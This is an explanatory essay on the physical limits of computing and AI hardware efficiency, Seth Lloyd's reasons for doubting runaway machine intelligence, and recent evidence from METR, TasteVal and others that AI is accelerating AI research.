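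Calculations per joule are still rising. For computers in general, they doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, according to figures cited by Ho and colleagues. Leading AI chips have improved faster than the post-2000 rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that their efficiency had doubled every two years. Computing per dollar is also rising. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI.

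The total computing power used for AI is growing fastest of all, mainly because companies are using more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months. If power doubles in a year and efficiency rises by 40%, a training run of the same length can use 2.8 times as much computing. On a logarithmic scale, a third of that growth comes from better chips.

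Lloyd was right that the old form of Moore's law was failing, but AI's computing power has since grown faster than Moore's law ever did. The electricity available to power it is also limited, and that limit is much nearer than any of Lloyd's.

### Nearer limits

Heat restricts a chip long before Lloyd's speed limit does. The H100 loses about 5 × 10^−17 joules as heat per switch, about 17,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. A chip that used the same power and still erased a bit at every switch could gain at most 14 doublings in switching speed, compared with 69 under the ordinary-matter limit.

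Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips can become in practice. Their estimate covers CMOS, the technology in almost all processors today, and adds up the two main costs of a calculation:

energy per calculation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

The estimate uses a range of values for each quantity that the most efficient possible chip might have. Each switch must use at least 3 × 10^−20 joules, about ten times the Landauer limit, because a bit held by a smaller energy barrier would often flip by accident. The simplest circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch per multiplication, and a realistic design might need 3,000 switches. The voltage range is 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

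They then drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit calculations per joule, which they converted to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so efficiency could still improve by about 200 times, or 7.7 doublings. At 40% a year, that would take 16 years. The uncertainty is large, and one standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times, or 11 to 21 years.

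Limits on energy efficiency also affect the price of AI. When the H100 cost $30,000, the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Cheaper manufacturing could reduce the price of the chip almost indefinitely, but once efficiency stops improving, the price of electricity sets a minimum cost for each calculation.

The estimate applies only to digital chips that store bits as electric charge and turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible designs, which recover some of that energy, could exceed the estimate but would need substantially different circuits.

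Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) examines how far AI could improve if physics were the only limit. Forethought, a research group, described it as a rough note. It measures progress in "effective compute", which treats better software as if it were extra hardware, and adds up three kinds of improvement.

For chip technology, Forethought took a figure of about two orders of magnitude of improvement from Ho and colleagues' estimate, then asked what would happen if engineers moved beyond conventional chips. At the Landauer limit, a joule is enough to erase 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumed ten erasures per 8-bit calculation, which gives 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, about six orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10^13. The assumption of ten erasures is generous, because even with Ho and colleagues' lowest figures for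 the number of switches and the energy of each, a conventional chip whose wiring used no energy would fall short of that efficiency by a factor of nearly 30.

Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could perhaps use 100 times more. Solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would let chip production grow by about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add nine more.

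The largest estimated gain available on Earth, twelve orders of magnitude, is from software. A person learns over a lifetime with roughly 10^24 calculations, while Forethought projected 10^29 for training GPT-6. That leaves room for a gain of five orders of magnitude if each calculation is equally useful. Forethought added another four to ten because AI could learn from better data and with better methods than a person does. The software estimate is the least certain part of the total, since it depends on a comparison with the brain, and Lloyd's limits don't apply to it.

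Forethought found room for about 23 orders of magnitude of growth in total on Earth, and 32 with all the Sun's energy. It also warned that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits.

AI could use up some of this room quickly. If its total electricity use doubled every year, as the power used to train the largest models has been doing, it would grow a hundredfold in under seven years, to 10–30% of the world's current supply. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as people could build power plants and improve chips and software.

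| Limit | Measure | Possible improvement | Doublings | Years at two per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | Calculations per joule | 200 times | 7.7 | 15 |
| Landauer limit, with one erasure per switch | Switches per joule | 17,000 times | 14 | 28 |
| Landauer limit, with ten erasures per calculation (Forethought) | Calculations per joule | 3 million times | 21.5 | 43 |
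| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | Operations per second per kilogram | 7 × 10^20 times | 69 | 138 |
| Ultimate laptop (Lloyd) | Operations per second per kilogram | 4 × 10^31 times | 105 | 210 |

All the rows start from the H100 except Forethought's, which starts from its own figure of 10^13 calculations per joule.

### Room to grow, or too distant to matter

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, used Lloyd's figures to argue that the physical limits of computing are high enough for exponential growth to continue through this century. His website had republished Lloyd's talk on the ultimate laptop in August 2001.

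The headroom calculations remove one possible objection to his forecast, that physics forbids so much computing. But they are not evidence that the growth will happen, because a high physical limit doesn't help anyone build better chips.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, wrote in 2014 that limits like Lloyd's were "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". He said that Lloyd's limits would let Moore's law continue for 150 years (Lloyd's own figure was 250) and Krauss's for 600, while the chip industry projected only 10 to 20 in its roadmap, for economic as well as technical reasons.

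Markov considered one fundamental limit reasonably tight, which David Fisher had published in 1988. Suppose a computer is made of small units in three-dimensional space, with signals travelling between them at a finite speed. In t steps, a signal can reach at most about t³ units, and each can perform at most t steps, so the machine can contribute at most about t⁴ steps to one answer. A job that takes a single processor T steps therefore takes at least about T^(1/4) steps, however many processors share it. On a flat chip, the minimum is about T^(1/3). For a job of 10^24 steps, that is about a million steps in three dimensions and a hundred million on a flat chip.

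Communication already limits real machines. Markov noted that a signal can no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle, and that wires cause most of the delay. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares AI chips by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as raw speed (listed in *Our latest work*).

Nearer limits are more relevant than Lloyd's but less secure, because engineers can sometimes avoid them by changing the technology. Markov gives the example of the laser light that manufacturers use to print circuits. Its wavelength is 193 nanometres, and a standard optics formula implies that it can't produce features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used it for their 14-nanometre generation of chips, by distorting the pattern in advance to cancel out the blur and making other refinements. Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The industry once expected 10-gigahertz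 processors from a generation of chips that ran at three to four gigahertz.

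## Lloyd's reasons for doubting runaway machine intelligence

Computing power could double many more times before it reaches Lloyd's limits, yet Lloyd doesn't expect runaway machine intelligence. He gave most of his reasons in the opening essay of *Possible Minds* (2019), John Brockman's collection of writing on AI. The essay is about the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Only one of the essay's arguments, that no exponential growth lasts forever, depends on physical limits. The others concern forecasting, brains, software and the way machines learn.

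### Forecasts that failed

Wiener's predictions were often wrong. He expected the price of a computer to fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands. He thought chess programs would look two or three moves ahead, but within fifty years a computer had beaten the world champion. He thought artificial limbs would soon exchange signals with their wearers' nerves, but seventy years later such limbs were still at an early stage. Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Lloyd added that in his own work on quantum computers, steps he expects to be easy often turn out to be impossible, and vice versa. He concluded that people should take the singularity "with a grain of salt".

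Wiener was too hopeful about artificial limbs and far too cautious about computers. This record of mistaken forecasts is a good reason to be unsure whether a singularity will happen, but not to conclude that it won't. It is also a reason to doubt Lloyd's own forecast, in a talk later that year, that a malign superintelligence is "centuries" away.

### Brains, software and slow learners

Lloyd next argued that millions of years of evolution have made brains extremely intricate. He asked the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio whether computers would soon emulate a brain, and Poggio replied, "Not a chance." Lloyd said that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of artificial neurons, mainly imitates the brain's ability to recognise patterns. But a machine can match a person at a task without copying a brain, as Lloyd's examples of chess and Go show.

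He also argued that raw processing power is not the same as sophisticated processing. Computers had become exponentially faster while many programs had barely improved, and in his view Microsoft Word had been getting worse since 1995. The general point is right, but Word is a poor guide to AI because AI developers look for changes that get better results from the same hardware. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has called these changes "compute multipliers".

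Lloyd doubted that machines could improve themselves rapidly, because they learn much as people do, from many examples and often with a teacher. He wrote that education is "as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers".

This does not account for the fact that a company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies, whereas every teenager has to start from the beginning. A machine that learns slowly can still speed up AI research by doing some of the work of the people who design and train the next model. Lloyd himself said in his 2019 talk that neural networks were already starting to design the next generation of programming systems.

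### The exchange with David Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers raised the case for a runaway in the discussion after Lloyd's talk. His argument had four steps:

1. Machines will reach human level in many areas, including the creation of AI.
2. Once they are slightly better than people at creating AI, they can make better AI than people can.
3. They can therefore make AI slightly better than themselves.
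4. The improved machines can do the same, and repeating the process leads to superintelligence.

The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that growth can level off, so a singularity isn't inevitable. He pointed to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer is no, as most computer scientists believe, progress on some problems could remain very slow. Chalmers said a singularity didn't have to be inevitable to be interesting, and that a 10% chance would be enough.

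Daniel Hillis, a computer designer, objected that the argument treats intelligence as a single quantity. A machine could be very smart and still be unable to make another smart machine, so any runaway growth might involve only a narrow skill. Chalmers answered that abilities tend to be correlated, so if one grew rapidly, others would follow. He added that even if they didn't, the ability to create AI would still grow rapidly.

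Lloyd said, "It's not going to go off to infinity," because computation is a physical process and there is a limit to how much anyone can do. He thought black hole computers were unlikely. Machines made of ordinary materials would use roughly an electron-volt per operation, and nature already computes at that energy.

Lloyd was right that machine intelligence cannot grow to infinity, but Chalmers concluded only that there would be superintelligence, which requires a machine far more capable than people. In the same talk, Lloyd estimated that the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, while his limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 10^40.

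A simple calculation shows that the physical ceiling matters little. Suppose AI doubles its ability in a year, and each later doubling takes 20% less time because better AI does more of the research. All the doublings together would take no more than five years, so ability would become infinite by then if physics allowed it. Physics doesn't, but the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would still take only about four and a half years. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last because good ideas were running out, the first ten would take about 26 years. Wilczek's reply, unlike Lloyd's, bears on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

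Lloyd gave a better example later in the discussion. Human population once grew faster than exponentially, which he explained by adding a term for interactions between people:

dN/dt = aN + bN²,

where N is the number of people and a and b are constants. The squared term makes N infinite at a definite date, which Lloyd put at around 2070 on past figures. Growth has since slowed, long before the planet ran out of atoms. A self-reinforcing trend can therefore end for reasons that have nothing to do with physical limits, though the example doesn't show that AI's will.

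The psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that people already create intelligences that surpass them, by having children, and generally find this hopeful. Stephen Wolfram, who like Lloyd has written a book treating the universe as a computer, said intelligence is just computation, which is everywhere, so it makes no sense to talk of ever-increasing intelligence. Chalmers replied that what matters is doing things people care about, such as curing diseases and winning wars, which Lloyd called a very good point. Chalmers's point also means that the number of operations a machine performs is a poor measure of its intelligence.

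### Counting the brain's operations

Lloyd has still made such counts. He based his 2019 figure on 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, each working 100 times per second. He put the brain's memory at roughly 10^15 bits. In the talk he expected machines to match both numbers within about half a century, while in the Wiener essay he gave two to four decades.

The largest machines had already reached Lloyd's figure for speed. Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2019, had a peak of about 2 × 10^17 calculations per second. A hundred H100 chips also reach that figure, and a single chip exceeds it by a factor of 150 if each transistor switch counts as an operation. Matching the memory takes about 1,600 chips at 80 gigabytes each, still a small number for an AI data centre. Lloyd's forecast was much too cautious. But Summit had nothing like a person's range of abilities, which supports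 his view that raw power isn't enough.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, counted differently. Their unit is the bio-op, one biologically active molecular change, such as the making or breaking of a chemical bond. In the brain, they counted the neurotransmitter molecules that carry signals across synapses:

10^11 neurons × 10 firings per second × 10^3 synapses × 10^4 molecules = 10^19 bio-ops per second.

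Counting each firing of a neuron or synapse instead gives 10^15 to 10^18 by their estimate, and counting only the information in the neurons' electrical spikes gives a few times 10^12. Estimates of the brain's computing power therefore vary by a factor of more than a million, depending on what counts as an operation. The inputs have also changed, since the 2025 figures imply 10^15 synapse firings per second, a hundredth of the 2019 number.

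### One body against all the data centres

*Natural Intelligence* was a response to a 2025 paper by Philip Kurian, who had estimated how much computation all life has performed. Kurian based his lower figure on photons emitted in protein fibres inside cells. For his upper figure, he assumed that living things compute with all the energy in their mass, much like Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Lloyd and Reilly counted only the energy that goes into chemical bonds. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, and changing a bond takes from a few hundredths of an electron-volt to a few electron-volts, which gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second for all life. Over four billion years, the total is 10^50 to 10^52, eight to ten orders of magnitude below Kurian's upper figure.

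More surprisingly, they then claimed that one human body has more processing power than all the world's data centres. A body uses about 100 watts, and they assumed that 1–10% of this goes into bio-ops at 0.1 to 1 electron-volt each. They reported a result of 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, but those inputs give 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20, about a sixteenth of that.

A bigger problem is that the comparison counts operations differently for computers and bodies. For computers, Lloyd and Reilly multiplied 10–100 billion processors by 10–100 billion operations per second each, which also comes to 10^20 to 10^22. This counts only a few dozen operations per processor per clock cycle, while the figure for the body counts every bond. Yet they write that a computer performs a logical operation when a transistor switches. By that definition, about 700 H100s match even the highest published figure for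 a human body.

Life on Earth still computes far more than all computers combined. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that computing worldwide uses about 10^11 watts. If each switch took 5 × 10^−17 joules, as in the H100, that power would allow 2 × 10^27 switches per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of their lowest figure for life.

Their argument about efficiency is stronger, since a bio-op takes 300 to 3,000 times less energy than an H100 loses per switch. But they overstated how much energy data centres use. Citing a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they gave half a terawatt for data centres in the United States, ten times what Americans consume in food. That is five times their own figure for all the computing in the world, and roughly the average electricity consumption of the whole country. Data centres use around a twentieth of the country's electricity, which is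 about as much energy as Americans get from food.

Lloyd and Reilly also compared the 10^14 to 10^15 bits of text used to train large language models with the 10^50 bio-ops that shaped living things. They concluded that it was "perhaps too soon" to expect AI to be as efficient and sophisticated as natural intelligence. But text and chemical reactions are hard to compare, and most of those reactions kept microbes alive without making anything more intelligent. AI also gets some of the results of evolution from human writing, without having to repeat the process. Lloyd and Reilly raised a more practical concern as well, that developers are running out of digital training data, which will be a bigger problem for robots and self-driving cars.

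### Shoelaces and chess

In 2019, Lloyd wrote that robots "still can't tie their own shoes". That example is now out of date, because Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying a shoelace in 2024, though one demonstration falls far short of the flexible movement he had in mind. He also said that the best chess players were humans working with computers. This had been true earlier, but by 2019 chess programs were so strong that a human partner probably added little.

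### AI that speeds up AI research

Lloyd's argument about slow learning implies that AI would do little to accelerate its own development. The most direct test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

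METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

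Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and compute multipliers. If only the multipliers speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to produce the overall acceleration. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

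rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental computing).

With the same computing, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten, because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. Experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each problem set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency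 of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

These findings go against Lloyd's claim that the evidence from machine learning "points in the opposite direction" from runaway machine intelligence. AI is already helping to build better AI, as Chalmers's argument requires. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

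Some of the best evidence for Lloyd's side comes from TasteVal itself. Models reached good results with less and less computing, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, although none of the human ones did either. Real research seldom comes with a clear score, and when they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant.

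METR found a similar weakness in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but there is no such check for choosing a research direction. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

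Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much AI can do in ordinary work. Forecasts based on METR's tests estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that the forecast lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

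The main uncertainty is whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Cotra points out that even maintaining the present pace requires increasing help from AI, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, progress will keep accelerating, and she says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

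Lloyd's "centuries" now looks very hard to defend as a confident forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at the much larger experiments AI companies run will improve at the same rate as skill on small problems with quick feedback.
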